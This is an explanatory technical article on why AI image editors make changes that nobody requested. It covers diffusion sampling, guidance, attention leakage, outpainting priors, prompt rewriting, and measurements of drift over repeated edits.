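# Unrequested changes by AI image editors

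## How image editors work and what counts as an unrequested change

An AI image editor takes a picture and returns a changed version of it. Most people now encounter instruction-based editors, which work from a written request such as "remove the sign" or "make the car red". OpenAI's GPT Image models, Google's Nano Banana, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and the open model Qwen-Image-Edit all accept such requests.

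These editors often change more than the request names. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) tested cosmetic surgery previews by asking GPT Image 2.6 to reshape the jaw and neck of a computer-generated face. The jawline changed, but the forehead and the skin around the eyes also became smoother, even though the prompt listed skin smoothing as something to avoid. This smoothing is an unrequested change, meaning a visible difference between source and output that the instruction neither asked for nor required.

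### From noise to an edited photograph

Most current editors are diffusion editors, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They work on a compressed version of the picture, made by a pair of neural networks called an autoencoder. One network shrinks the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and the other turns a latent back into pixels. This compression loses information, so passing a picture through the autoencoder changes it even when nobody edits anything. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) points out that encoding a decoded picture again does not recover the latent it came from, and that each round trip loses detail and shifts colours.

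The editing happens between those two stages. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes the design that recent editors share. The network works on tokens, short lists of numbers that each represent a fragment of text or a small patch of a picture. It receives tokens for the instruction, the source picture and the target picture. The instruction and source tokens stay fixed, while the target tokens begin as pure noise. At each step, the network processes all three sets together and estimates how to move the target tokens closer to a finished picture, and the sampler moves them a little in that direction. After the last step, the decoder turns the target tokens into the output. Engineers call this dependence on the text and the source "conditioning", and a sampling setting called guidance can strengthen it.

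The network learns to do this from examples of finished edits. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the editor FLUX.1 Kontext, whose training mixes the latent of a finished picture with noise in a random proportion. The network then predicts the difference between the noise and the clean latent, given the source latent and the instruction. Where those two inputs don't determine a detail, the prediction tends towards what finished pictures usually looked like in training, a tendency called the learned prior.

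The editor generates the whole image from noise, using the source tokens as a reference, rather than copying the untouched part of the photograph. When it edits a jawline, it also redraws the forehead. He et al. attribute unrequested changes to this design, because it has no explicit mechanism for limiting where the edit applies. In their examples, Qwen-Image-Edit beautified a person in a portrait when asked to add something to the picture, and moved an elephant when asked to remove something else.

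Older methods start differently but have the same problem. Some add noise to the source photograph and then remove it under a new description. The amount of noise determines how much the edit can change. Others run the denoising process backwards to find the noise that would have produced the source, then run it forwards with altered text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SR-Edit* that most editing pipelines start from a noisy state and work on the whole image, which lets backgrounds, textures and faces change even when the requested edit succeeds.

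Image forensics provides independent evidence that the whole picture changes. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Edit* that an instruction-based editor leaves its own trace over the entire image, whereas a splice leaves local traces, such as a seam. They trained detectors on one editor's output, and the detectors still flagged that editor's pictures after the researchers had undone the edit.

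The definition used here includes the word "visible" to exclude traces that only a detector can find. Most stray differences are faint. Wang and colleagues compared pixel changes inside and outside the regions that human annotators had marked for editing. The average change was 2.32 times larger inside, and 7.71 times larger once they filtered out low-level noise. The differences outside were small and scattered.

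Sources disagree about how much of this people can see. Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* that the latest editors preserve a scene almost pixel for pixel, yet Ilyosbekov's smoothed forehead came from a newer model than any they had in mind. Both can be right, because Küchler and colleagues worked with indoor scenes, and small changes are much more noticeable in a face than on a wall. Even in the indoor scenes, they had to allow for some editors shifting the exposure and white balance of the whole photograph.

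### Inpainting, outpainting and masks

Other tools generate only part of a picture. Inpainting creates new content inside a marked region, and outpainting extends the picture beyond its original border. Both rely on a mask, a map of which pixels the edit may change. If the software copies every pixel outside the mask from the source, those pixels cannot change.

That guarantee requires someone to draw the mask, and Wang and colleagues note that hand-drawn boundaries are often inaccurate, so the edit affects things it should have left alone. Much research therefore aims to infer the region from the instruction, which removes the labour but makes it uncertain again which area the edit will change.

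A mask in the interface is not always a mask in this strict sense, either. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes masking with GPT Image as "entirely prompt-based", meaning the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, the company's support account confirmed that masked edits worked as expected in the older DALL-E 2, and that the fault users had reported in gpt-image-1 was a known limitation. For the current model, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells developers to write "change only X", list what must stay the same and check the rest of the result against the original. If part of the image must stay identical to the pixel, the guide recommends pasting the approved edit back into the original.

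Outpainting raises a different difficulty, because a tool can keep every original pixel intact and still add a great deal of invented content. The source image doesn't show what lay beyond its edges. Adobe's *Expand images with generative AI* explains that in Photoshop's web version, the user drags the corners of the canvas outwards and may leave the prompt box empty, in which case the tool fills the new area based on the surrounding pixels.

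### Changes that the request brings with it

Some changes outside the object named in a request are part of a correct edit. If a user asks an editor to remove a lit lamp, the lamp's light should go too. Küchler and colleagues took about a thousand pairs of photographs of indoor scenes, each pair showing the same view with a lamp on and off, so the real photographs show which shadows and highlights should change. Similarly, *PICABench* (2025), a test of physical realism, requires an editor that removes an object to remove its shadow and reflections.

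Some edits have mechanical consequences. *DOMINO* (Sung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a board resting on stacks of cups. Removing the right-hand stack should make the board shift, but the editor tested left it in place without that support. A measure that rewards unchanged pixels would have rated this result highly. An edit can also require some properties of an object to change while others stay the same. In another example from the paper, an edit changes the shape of a piece of paper, so its shadow must change too, but its material and identity should not.

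It is less obvious which other changes a request implies. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) asked an editor to change a shop sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore". The editor also changed a menu elsewhere in the scene from "Old Wang Special Noodles" to "Xinhua Special Noodles". Across five editors, 3.49% to 11.46% of the pixels changed outside the box marked for editing. Li and Chu argue that such spillover partly reflects real knowledge of how things in the world go together, because the share of related changes stays at 40% to 58% at any distance from the edit.

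This is weaker evidence than it sounds. They set the threshold for "related" at roughly the median similarity score, so about half the changed regions would pass on any data. Whatever the explanation, the menu counts as an unrequested change. A real shopkeeper might well reprint it, but new letters on a sign do not alter a menu in the way that switching off a lamp darkens a wall. (A bookstore's special noodles also suggest association more than understanding.)

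Global edits need a separate test. A style transfer, such as turning a photograph into a watercolour, may legitimately change every pixel, so locality (how well the changes stay within the area the instruction concerns) cannot reveal unrequested changes. The test must instead be whether the content is preserved, with the same people in the same positions. The same applies to repairs to image quality. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which sorts edits into types for scoring, counts haze removal as a success only if it introduces no unintended change of meaning.

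Failing to make the requested edit is a separate fault from making an unrequested change. Chen and colleagues list unimplemented changes and unintended changes separately for each output, because a single score would not distinguish them. An editor that returns the image unchanged has no unintended changes. Ilyosbekov found that FLUX 3 tended to respond to the facelift request with near-copies of the source, which score well on preservation. An output can also have both faults, or make the requested edit along with an unintended change. When asked to include a cake, the editor that Chen and colleagues had trained to avoid unintended changes added one but replaced the dish already on the table.

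### Sorting the differences in "add glasses"

Chen and colleagues mention "add glasses" as a simple instruction that leads an editor to subtly alter a person's hair and skin. Suppose the source is a side-lit, head-and-shoulders portrait of a woman in front of a bookshelf. The table sorts ten differences that might appear in the output. "Permissible" differences are those that the instruction leaves open and that the new object could plausibly bring with it.

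| Difference in the output | Sorting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and lenses sit on her face | Required | The instruction names them |
| The frames hide part of her eyebrows | Required | A solid object covers what lies behind it |
| A thin shadow falls across her cheek | Required | The side light would cast one |
| The frames are round and black | Permissible | The instruction does not specify a style |
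| The lenses show a faint reflection | Permissible | Real lenses sometimes do |
| A lock of hair now lies over one arm of the glasses | Permissible | Putting glasses on can move hair |
| The shelf behind her holds different books | Unrequested | Altered region |
| Her freckles are gone | Unrequested | Altered attribute of the target |
| Her nose and jaw are narrower, and she looks like someone else | Unrequested | Altered identity |
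| The picture now reaches her waist and shows a low-cut top | Unrequested | Invented content |

Published tests make these distinctions in similar but not identical ways. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) has a class called "Acceptable Side Effect" for things hidden by the newly added object, such as the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues instruct their language model to exclude anything the request directly implies before it counts faults, so the shadow should not count. The broader evaluation prompt in *TECCI* (2026) asks for every change the instruction did not request, including changes to lighting, colour palette, object positions, facial features and textures, so a literal reader could list the shadow too.

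A slight warming of the whole portrait would be harder to classify. Küchler and colleagues built their scores to ignore shifts in exposure and white balance, reasoning that a photographer might adjust both when a lamp comes on. Adding glasses gives no reason to adjust either, so here a visible shift is unrequested. The wording of the request matters just as much. "Add glasses and make this a polished professional headshot" would permit some skin smoothing, while "make me look better" barely specifies which changes are wanted. People can reasonably disagree about what such a vague request covers, even if they share a definition of an unrequested change.

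### Four kinds of unrequested change

Altered regions, the easiest kind to describe, are parts of the picture that the editor changes even though the instruction does not concern them, like the bookshelf or the noodle menu. Many tests check for this kind of change. *GEditBench v2* (2026), for instance, has its judge check whether regions outside the explicit scope of the instruction have changed, including in style or mood.

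A test that checks only where an image changed can miss unrequested changes to the target itself. If a user asks for a car to be made red and the editor also changes its wheels, every changed pixel is still on the car. Similarly, an editor asked to add glasses to a face may also remove the person's freckles. To catch these cases, someone has to specify which properties of the target may change, as well as where the target is.

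Altered identity is a different harm from altered attributes. Several small changes to the nose, eyes and jaw may each look trivial but together produce a different person. An editor can also remove every wrinkle and leave the sitter recognisable. So a face-matching score and a list of altered features measure different things.

Invented content appears where the source shows nothing. When a user extends a headshot downwards, the editor has to generate what is below the shoulders from the few hints in the portrait. There are no original pixels to compare with the new area, so the only test is whether the new material goes beyond what the source and the request support. Plainly continuing a visible collar is a reasonable guess, but adding a bikini under it would be a sexualised fill, meaning generated content that makes a person's clothing, body or pose more revealing or sexual than the source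 or the request warrants.

Sexual edits that a user asks for are a different problem. When a user tells an editor to undress a person in a photograph and it complies, the output may be abusive and illegal, but the change was requested. Preventing it depends on refusing the instruction and protecting the person shown. Making editors better at preserving what the user didn't ask to change would not prevent it.

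## Theory: how learned priors enter an edit

A diffusion editor draws its output at random from a distribution that it learned in training. Write x for the source picture, c for the instruction and y for the output. The editor then samples from

p(y | x, c)

which stands for the probability of each possible output given that source and that request. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, described their early instruction-based editor in these terms. When they kept the photograph and the instruction fixed and varied only the starting noise, the editor produced different edits.

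### Why untouched parts can change

An ideal editor would put all of its probability on outputs that match the source everywhere outside the target, but the formula does not require this. It conditions on the source as evidence of what the output should look like, and evidence only shifts probabilities. A photograph of a freckled woman makes a freckled output far more likely, but a smooth-skinned output keeps some probability.

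Small leftovers add up across a picture. Suppose a portrait has 20 details that the edit should leave alone, and the editor keeps each one with probability 0.97. If the details vary independently, all 20 survive in only 0.97^20, or about 54%, of the outputs. (The numbers are invented, and real details are not independent: an editor that smooths the forehead will probably smooth the cheeks too.)

Training could in principle close this gap. The network learns by minimising the squared error of its prediction, and the prediction that does this best is an average over every finished picture compatible with the current noise, the source and the instruction. If the two pictures in every training pair matched perfectly outside the target, that average would equal the source there, and the editor would learn to copy it. Brooks and colleagues generated both pictures of each pair with a text-to-image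 model and kept the pairs that were similar enough, so their editor also learned from incidental differences. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because modern editors are not explicitly trained to make minimal changes, and in models like FLUX.1 Kontext locality is left to emerge from pretraining. They add that even a confined change in the latent can spread across the picture, because the decoder that turns latents into pixels is highly nonlinear.

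Wang and colleagues add the missing requirement as further evidence by also conditioning on the output being equal to the source outside the edited region. This multiplies the old distribution by a factor that measures how likely a half-finished picture is to end up meeting the condition. Computing the factor exactly is generally intractable, so they approximate it from the mismatch between the source and the editor's current estimate of the finished picture.

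An ordinary editor has no such factor, so the learned prior determines whatever is left unspecified. Brooks and colleagues gave the example of two instructions, "Make them look like flight attendants" and "Make them look like doctors". Neither instruction mentioned gender, but the results reflected correlations between profession and gender in the training data.

### How guidance trades the source against the text

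Guidance changes the balance between these influences by comparing several predictions. At each denoising step, InstructPix2Pix estimates the noise three times: with neither source nor instruction, with the source alone, and with both. Call these estimates e(∅, ∅), e(x, ∅) and e(x, c). The sampler then uses

e(∅, ∅) + s_I × [e(x, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T × [e(x, c) − e(x, ∅)]

The first term is the model's estimate without the source or the instruction, so it represents pictures in general. The first bracket is the change that the source makes to that estimate, and s_I scales it. The second bracket is the further change that the instruction makes once the model has the source, and s_T scales it. To teach one network all three estimates, Brooks and colleagues withheld the source in 5% of training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%.

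With both strengths at 1, everything cancels except e(x, c), and the editor samples from the distribution it learned. Brooks and colleagues typically got their best results elsewhere, with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5. Collecting the terms for s_T = 7.5 and s_I = 1.5 gives

7.5 × e(x, c) − 6 × e(x, ∅) − 0.5 × e(∅, ∅)

So the sampler moves strongly away from the edits the model would make to this source without an instruction, and towards those the instruction makes more likely. This helps the requested change appear, but the subtraction applies to every point of the latent, including points far from the target. If "add glasses" slightly shifts the prediction for skin, perhaps because people with glasses tend to appear in a certain kind of portrait, the sampler multiplies that shift by 7.5 too.

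Brooks and colleagues held s_T at 7.5, varied s_I from 1.0 to 2.2, and found that outputs closer to the source showed less of the requested change. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) likewise notes that raising s_I preserves detail but weakens the instruction, while raising s_T risks over-editing. Neither setting can specify that only the shirt should change and the face should stay the same, because each is a single number that applies to the whole picture.

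### Attention leakage and inversion error

Guidance amplifies stray influences, but they can arise elsewhere, including in attention, the operation by which each patch of the picture takes a weighted average of information from the words and from other patches. The standard weighting function makes every weight positive, so every word has some influence on every patch. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes attention as a soft, global mixing process with no explicit locality constraint, which lets features spread between things that the prompt keeps apart. This spread is called attention leakage. In an example from *Shifting the Breaking Point of Flow Matching for Multi-Instance Editing* (2026), the word "red" belongs to one object but affects the region of another, a car.

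*BindEdit* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage in edits with several objects. In the first, the words for different targets interfere with each other. For example, a request to turn two birds into a teddy bear and a cat produced a single blended creature. In the second, words for an object that should stay the same affect the regions that should change. One source image showed four paintings of dogs, three of which were meant to become two birds and a rabbit. The prompt still needed the phrase "a dog" for the fourth painting, and that phrase left canine features in the other three.

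Their remedy steers the attention weights so that each phrase acts mainly on its own region. The edited objects matched their descriptions better, but the background was not protected. Background difference, on a perceptual measure where lower is better, rose from 0.150 without the constraints to 0.157 with the binding constraint and 0.160 with all three. Leakage between objects therefore seems to explain many botched edits better than it explains altered backgrounds. But the test can't rule out leakage as a cause of background change, because the constraints applied to the edited objects and didn't penalise changes elsewhere.

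Inversion error affects only the older editors that run the denoising steps in reverse to find the noise that would generate the source image. Each reversed step needs a prediction for a noisier picture that the editor has not reached yet, so the editor uses the prediction for the current picture instead. This makes the recovered noise slightly wrong, and running the steps forwards again produces a slightly different photograph even when no edit is requested. Editors that receive the source as tokens avoid this error because they don't need to recover the noise, but they still lose detail in the autoencoder.

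### Bounds on leakage and drift

*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes guidance, leakage and inversion error together mathematically. Its main assumption is that each denoising step is Lipschitz, meaning that for some number L, two inputs a distance d apart produce outputs at most L × d apart. If L is above 1, a step can magnify a small error.

For inversion, the error in the reconstructed source is at most the error in the starting noise multiplied by the L of every step, plus a contribution from each step's inaccuracy. Over 50 steps, the initial error can grow by up to a factor of 2.7 if L is 1.02 at every step, and by up to a factor of 117 if L is 1.1.

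Hu and colleagues then show that stronger guidance raises the limit on L, so the same small error may do more damage. Their formula multiplies the network's sensitivity by 1 + s, where s is the guidance scale, but this factor is too low for large s. They assume separate limits on the sensitivity of the guided and unguided predictions, and the difference between two such predictions can be twice as sensitive as either. The correct factor under that assumption is 2s − 1 for any s of at least 1, which gives 14 rather than 8.5 at a scale of 7.5. Stronger guidance still raises the limit on L with the corrected factor.

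A small change Δ inside the target region can leak outside it. In the next step, the outside changes by at most J × Δ (ignoring much smaller terms), where J measures how strongly the outside of the step's output depends on the inside of its input. Attention makes J greater than zero. An editor can remove this leakage by overwriting the outside with a suitably noised copy of the source at every step, but this may leave a visible seam.

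Their last bound covers repeated edits, where each output becomes the next source. It compares the actual sequence of pictures with an ideal one. Here L describes a whole edit rather than a single step, and ε_k is the error that edit number k adds, counting from 0. After K edits,

distance from ideal ≤ L^K × (distance at the start) + the sum of L^(K−1−k) × ε_k for k from 0 to K−1

Both sequences normally start from the same photograph, so the first term is zero. If each edit adds an error of at most one unit, the limits are as follows.

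| L for a whole edit | Limit after 5 edits | Limit after 10 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 13.2 | 113.3 |

The Lipschitz assumption is easy for real editors to satisfy, because almost any network has some finite L over the range of ordinary pictures. The value of L is what matters, and Hu and colleagues don't measure it. They call the numbers in their tables "hypothetical but realistic", so the tables illustrate the theory but don't test it.

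The theorem also treats an edit as a fixed function of the picture, whereas Brooks and colleagues got different edits from the same input by changing the noise. Treating each draw of noise as a separate function solves this, but the error term must then include all the variation between draws, and there is no reason to expect it to be small. A vague request such as "make me look better" is also a problem because it has no single ideal output to measure error against.

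A faithful editor cannot have L below 1, the case in which the total error stays bounded however many edits follow. Suppose two photographs differ only in the background, and the editor is asked to make the same change to the person in each. If it preserves both backgrounds, the outputs differ at least as much as the sources did, so L is at least 1. An editor with L below 1 would make different photographs more alike with every edit, losing some of what distinguished the sources. For a faithful editor, then, the theorem can guarantee at best that the total error is no more than the sum of the errors from each edit.

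If L is above 1, the bound allows the distance between two pictures to grow exponentially, but it is only an upper limit. The distance can't grow without end because pixel values have a fixed range. How fast pictures actually drift has to be measured.

### Outpainting: when the source is silent

In outpainting, unlike in all of these cases, the source doesn't show what the area being edited should look like, so the model can legitimately use its learned prior to fill it. Neog, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Subject Clarity in Image Outpainting with Multiscale Wavelet Supervision*, study pictures whose border cuts through the main subject. The model receives the visible pixels, a mask and a text description. They found that existing models often produce a continuation that is plausible but wrong for the particular subject, with altered textures, distorted lettering or invented structure.

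Bayes' rule describes what a perfectly trained model would do:

p(missing part | visible part) ∝ p(visible part | missing part) × p(missing part)

The last factor is the prior, or how common each kind of missing part is in the training pictures. The factor before it measures how well each candidate fits the visible crop. (The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".)

Suppose that, for a portrait of a woman in a T-shirt, the only two candidates for the clothing below the frame are a T-shirt and a strapless top. In this invented example, 60% of similar training pictures show the strapless top and 40% show the T-shirt.

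A tight crop shows only her face and neck. Those pixels are equally likely with either garment, so the crop cancels out and the prior stands: 60% strapless, 40% T-shirt. A wider crop includes the top of her shoulder, with fabric on it. Suppose fabric appears there in 95% of pictures with a T-shirt and 5% of pictures with a strapless top. The probability of a strapless top is now

(0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7%

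A strip of cloth has reduced the wrong answer from 60% to 7%, with the same model and the same prior.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested this principle on a related task, reconstructing sharp pictures from very blurred ones. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then gave it blurred pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats. One of their methods, posterior sampling, draws each answer in proportion to its probability. When they shrank every picture to a single pixel, posterior sampling turned 102 cats into dogs and 106 dogs into cats. Guessing from the prior alone would give about 100 of each error. With an 8-by-8 grid of pixels, it turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats.

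By contrast, an older method called PULSE, given the same 8-by-8 grids, turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of the 500 dogs into cats. Jalal and colleagues explain why a method that aims for the most accurate single answer does this. If a cat is never more than twice as likely as a dog to produce the blurred picture, "dog" always has a probability of at least two thirds, and such a method draws a dog every time. A skewed output can therefore come from the training data, from the way the method picks an answer, or from both.

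These experiments used older generators and did not extend any pictures, so they support the principle but do not give rates for current outpainting tools. Because a sampler's output varies between runs, one startling extension of a headshot shows that an outcome is possible but not how often it occurs. Measuring the rate requires many runs, and detecting a skew requires comparing, for example, matched portraits of women and men.

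With the tight crop, even perfect sampling would put the woman in the strapless top 60% of the time. Interpreting the crop better can't fix this, because the crop doesn't show what she is wearing. A user can supply that information in words ("she is wearing a grey T-shirt"), or a developer can design the tool to fill such gaps conservatively, whatever the training pictures show.

### Sharpening a 60/40 split

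Guidance can push a model further than the learned proportions. A common account holds that it samples from

p(y | c)^γ × p(y)^(1−γ)

where c now stands for everything the model receives, including the crop, and γ is the guidance strength. If γ is 1, this is the learned distribution. Larger values sharpen it.

For the tight crop, if strapless tops and T-shirts are equally common in pictures generally, the second factor is the same for both and cancels out. With an exponent of 3, the remaining factors are 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, or 77% and 23% after rescaling. The exponent raises the majority from 60% to 77% with no change in the training data or the crop.

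This result depends on the assumption of even odds. If the general split is also 60/40, the crop and the request add no information, and guidance leaves the split at 60/40. If the general split is 75/25, the same calculation gives 27% strapless and 73% T-shirt, which reverses the majority. On this account, guidance exaggerates how the condition shifts the general split, so it amplifies a stereotype only where the condition makes the stereotype more likely than usual.

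Real samplers follow the formula only approximately. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) attribute this to the order of operations. The formula sharpens the distribution of finished pictures, while guidance sharpens the distribution of noisy pictures at each step. Sharpening after adding noise gives a different result from sharpening before, so the steps don't lead to the distribution that the formula describes.

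They prove the mismatch in a case simple enough to solve exactly, where a single number represents the picture. For γ = 3, the formula predicts a variance of 0.5. The two standard samplers they analyse give about 0.39 and 0.25, so both concentrate the outputs more than the formula predicts. The error can also go the other way. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, show a one-dimensional example in which the sampler keeps some probability on a group of outputs that the formula nearly eliminates. The 77/23 figure therefore shows the kind of change to expect from guidance, but a real editor's split might be more or less skewed.

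Metzer and colleagues also prove that the sharpened distribution is the best possible tradeoff between following the condition and staying close to what the model learned. As guidance increases, each further gain in agreement with the condition requires a larger departure from the learned distribution. At an exponent of 3, a small gain in agreement adds twice that amount of departure. They measured the actual sampler in an older model that generates pictures from category labels, and found that it departed further from the learned distribution than this minimum.

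Metzer and colleagues showed this loss of variety in a current model, FLUX.2, by generating pictures at increasing guidance. Without added guidance, the pictures for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, a recommended setting, the pictures of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still differed in building and framing at 13. Both tests generated pictures from text, but an outpainting tool that uses guidance also has to fill in whatever its crop and prompt leave open, so it may lose variety in the same way.

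### When another model rewrites the request

There is a rival explanation for some unrequested changes, especially in chat products. The image model may have done what its prompt asked, but the prompt was not the user's. If a language model first turns the request c into a longer prompt c′, the probability of an output becomes

p(y | x, c) = the sum over all c′ of p(c′ | x, c) × p(y | x, c′)

A prompt rewriter adds a second learned prior, over words. If a user writes "extend this photo downwards" and the rewriter adds "in a summer dress", the prompt specifies the clothing before the image model starts. The user did not request the dress, but the image model receives it as an instruction, so training that model to preserve more of the source would not remove it.

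Some image systems add text that the user didn't write. In 2023, OpenAI's API rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 to add detail and returned the new wording with the picture. DALL-E 3 made pictures only from text, so this is a precedent for rewriting prompts, not evidence of how current products handle edits. In outpainting, Neog and colleagues pair every picture with a scene description written by a vision-language model. The description is meant to help by narrowing the range of plausible continuations, but if it is inaccurate, it steers the model toward the wrong content.

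Rewriting cannot be the whole explanation, because unrequested changes also appear in editors that have no rewriting step. Brooks and colleagues list excessive changes and failure to isolate the named object among the faults of InstructPix2Pix, one such editor. To find the cause in a particular chat product, one can record the rewritten prompt and then run the image model many times on the same photograph, half with that prompt and half with the user's own words. The language model introduced the dress if it appears only with the rewritten prompt, and the image model did if it appears equally often with both.

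## Experiments on where drift enters and how it accumulates

When a user asks for ten changes in a row, the editor usually works from its own output for the last nine. Several groups have run editors repeatedly to measure drift, the growing difference from the original that the instructions don't account for. They did so because the bound that Hu and colleagues derived doesn't show how fast errors build up in a real editor.

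Drift can consist of compression damage, content changes or both. Compression damage comes from the autoencoder and looks like noise, blur or a colour cast. Content changes alter what the picture shows, such as a person's eye colour or the position of an aircraft, and may reflect the learned prior. A better autoencoder would reduce compression damage but would not stop an editor from redrawing someone's face.

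### Separating the autoencoder from the denoising network

If the instruction is to change nothing, every difference in the output is the editor's own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, used ten such prompts, including "Keep the image unchanged", and fed each output back in for ten rounds. (A DiT, or diffusion transformer, is the network that does the denoising in most current editors.)

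Write z for the latent of the picture, G(z) for the latent that the DiT returns, and Φ(z) for that latent after the autoencoder has decoded and re-encoded it. One round then changes the latent by

Φ(z) − z = [G(z) − z] + [Φ(z) − G(z)]

The first bracket is the DiT's share of the drift and the second is the autoencoder's. To see how each share builds up, Wang and colleagues ran two loops on FLUX.2 and on an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3. One loop passed the latent from one DiT run to the next without decoding it. The other encoded and decoded the picture without editing it.

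Wang and colleagues compared the loops by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are broad patterns such as overall colour, tone and layout, while high frequencies are fine patterns such as texture and outlines. The DiT loop drifted more at low frequencies. The autoencoder's error was relatively stronger at high frequencies and stayed fairly stable from round to round. When they removed the autoencoder step between rounds of the full pipeline, fine detail survived much better, but most of the low-frequency drift remained. In some cases the autoencoder had kept the colours steadier. They conclude that the DiT is the main source of drift in what a picture shows, contrary to the common view that repeated compression is to blame.

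The proposed correction, VAE-LFA, adjusts only the latent's low frequencies and leaves fine detail unchanged. After each round, it averages the latent over small windows to extract the coarse part, then shifts and rescales each channel of that part to match the mean and spread to a running average from earlier rounds. On FLUX.2, the method also skips the decoding and re-encoding between rounds.

The tests used 120 photographs and illustrations and scored each result with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. After ten rounds of no-change prompts, FLUX.2 averaged 0.46 without the correction and 0.26 with it. When Wang and colleagues removed only the round trips through the autoencoder, the average was 0.32, so skipping the autoencoder accounted for about two thirds of the improvement and aligning the low frequencies for the other third. By average pixel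 difference, the two steps contributed about equally. On these scores the autoencoder was a substantial source of drift, although the DiT may well change colour and tone more.

The correction had mixed results on commercial editors, where Wang and colleagues could only process the pictures between calls. It lowered the average LPIPS for Qwen Image 2.0 from 0.76 to 0.62 but left Seedream 4.0 at 0.62. It can also weaken large changes that the user wants, such as turning a black image white.

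*FlowCast* (2026), a paper on speeding up these models, applied a series of edits and then reverted them. Most of the original structure came back with 50 denoising steps per edit, but with 25 steps the results were noticeably different, and the differences grew with each further edit. Halving the steps does not alter the autoencoder, so the extra drift came from the DiT's denoising.

### A hundred copies of one picture

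In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Nano Banana Pro for 100 steps at a time, mostly asking for "an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations". They started from 13 images, repeated most settings five times, and collected 28,000 outputs for over $4,000. The pictures visibly decayed after roughly 5 to 10 steps. Noise like television static built up, textures dissolved, and some pictures turned green. Adding a request to remove noise did not stop this.

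Some of the changes don't look like noise. One starting image was a grid of nine cartoon portraits with red, orange, purple and blue in the eyes. After the second step, the model no longer reproduced the exact colours, and it soon reduced them to red and blue. All the colour gradients in the eyes were gone within five steps. The model's summary of its reasoning, returned with the picture, mentioned only red and blue. This suggests that the model loses some details when it describes the picture in its reasoning, much as a prompt rewriter might, although the summary doesn't show the full reasoning.

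Tang and colleagues also asked for one new piece of fruit on a table at every step. The model sometimes replaced a fruit instead, such as a papaya with a watermelon. In another run, it failed to add an eighth apple three times in succession, although its summary gave the count as eight each time, and then it added a whole row. The newly added fruit sometimes looked cleaner than the noisy table around it, which suggests that the damage builds up in content the model has redrawn many times.

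Three other editors degraded the image in different ways over 20 steps. Nano Banana 2 Fast drew wrinkles along the contours of objects, and FLUX.2 [dev] scattered dots over them. Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and copied objects from the right side of the image to the left. Because the open models also degraded the image, the invisible watermark in Google's outputs can't be the only cause.

All 13 starting images were AI-generated, and Tang and colleagues left out photorealistic human faces because distorted faces are disturbing. Their figure of 5 to 10 steps may therefore not apply to a photograph of a person.

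### A preservation score that rises as the picture drifts

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Banana*, use the term "prior-induced editing drift" for a less obvious form of drift. The image can look realistic after every turn, even as the areas that nobody asked to edit gradually move towards the texture and style that the generator tends to produce.

They noticed it while testing editors on 96 sessions of three edits each, using 4K photographs. One of their scores was PSNR, which is higher when the pixels of two pictures match more closely. They calculated it only on the background, which they defined as the pixels that changed least during an edit. For several editors this score rose from turn to turn, as if they were getting better at preserving the background.

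Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the score rises because each redraw brings the picture closer to the generator's own style, leaving less for the next redraw to change. For illustration, suppose the background shifts by 4 units in the first turn, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, always in the same direction. Each turn preserves its own source better than the last, but the background ends up 7 units from the original.

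They report seeing a move towards a preferred texture in the pictures, but they did not measure whether the backgrounds became statistically more like the generator's usual output, so the direction of the drift is also an interpretation. The choice of pixels may also contribute to the rising score. A badly altered patch of wall no longer counts as background, so the calculation leaves out some of the worst unrequested changes. Comparing every turn with the original photograph, over a region fixed in advance, would avoid both problems.

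Scores that rate a single picture without a reference can mislead in the same way. Tang and colleagues tested 23 of them, and 21 rated a degraded copy above a cleaner one for at least some images. One image's BRISQUE score, where lower is better, fell from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, even though the copying had visibly ruined the image.

### Does lost detail cause the drift?

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *FreqEdit*, attribute drift to the loss of high frequencies, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute it to low frequencies. They argue that fine detail preserves a person's identity, and that as it fades the editor relies more on its learned prior, producing frontal poses and average-sized faces. To test this, they altered the fine detail of source pictures once, before editing began, by smoothing textures or sharpening edges. Both treatments sped up the decay, and bodies became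 deformed as early as the third turn.

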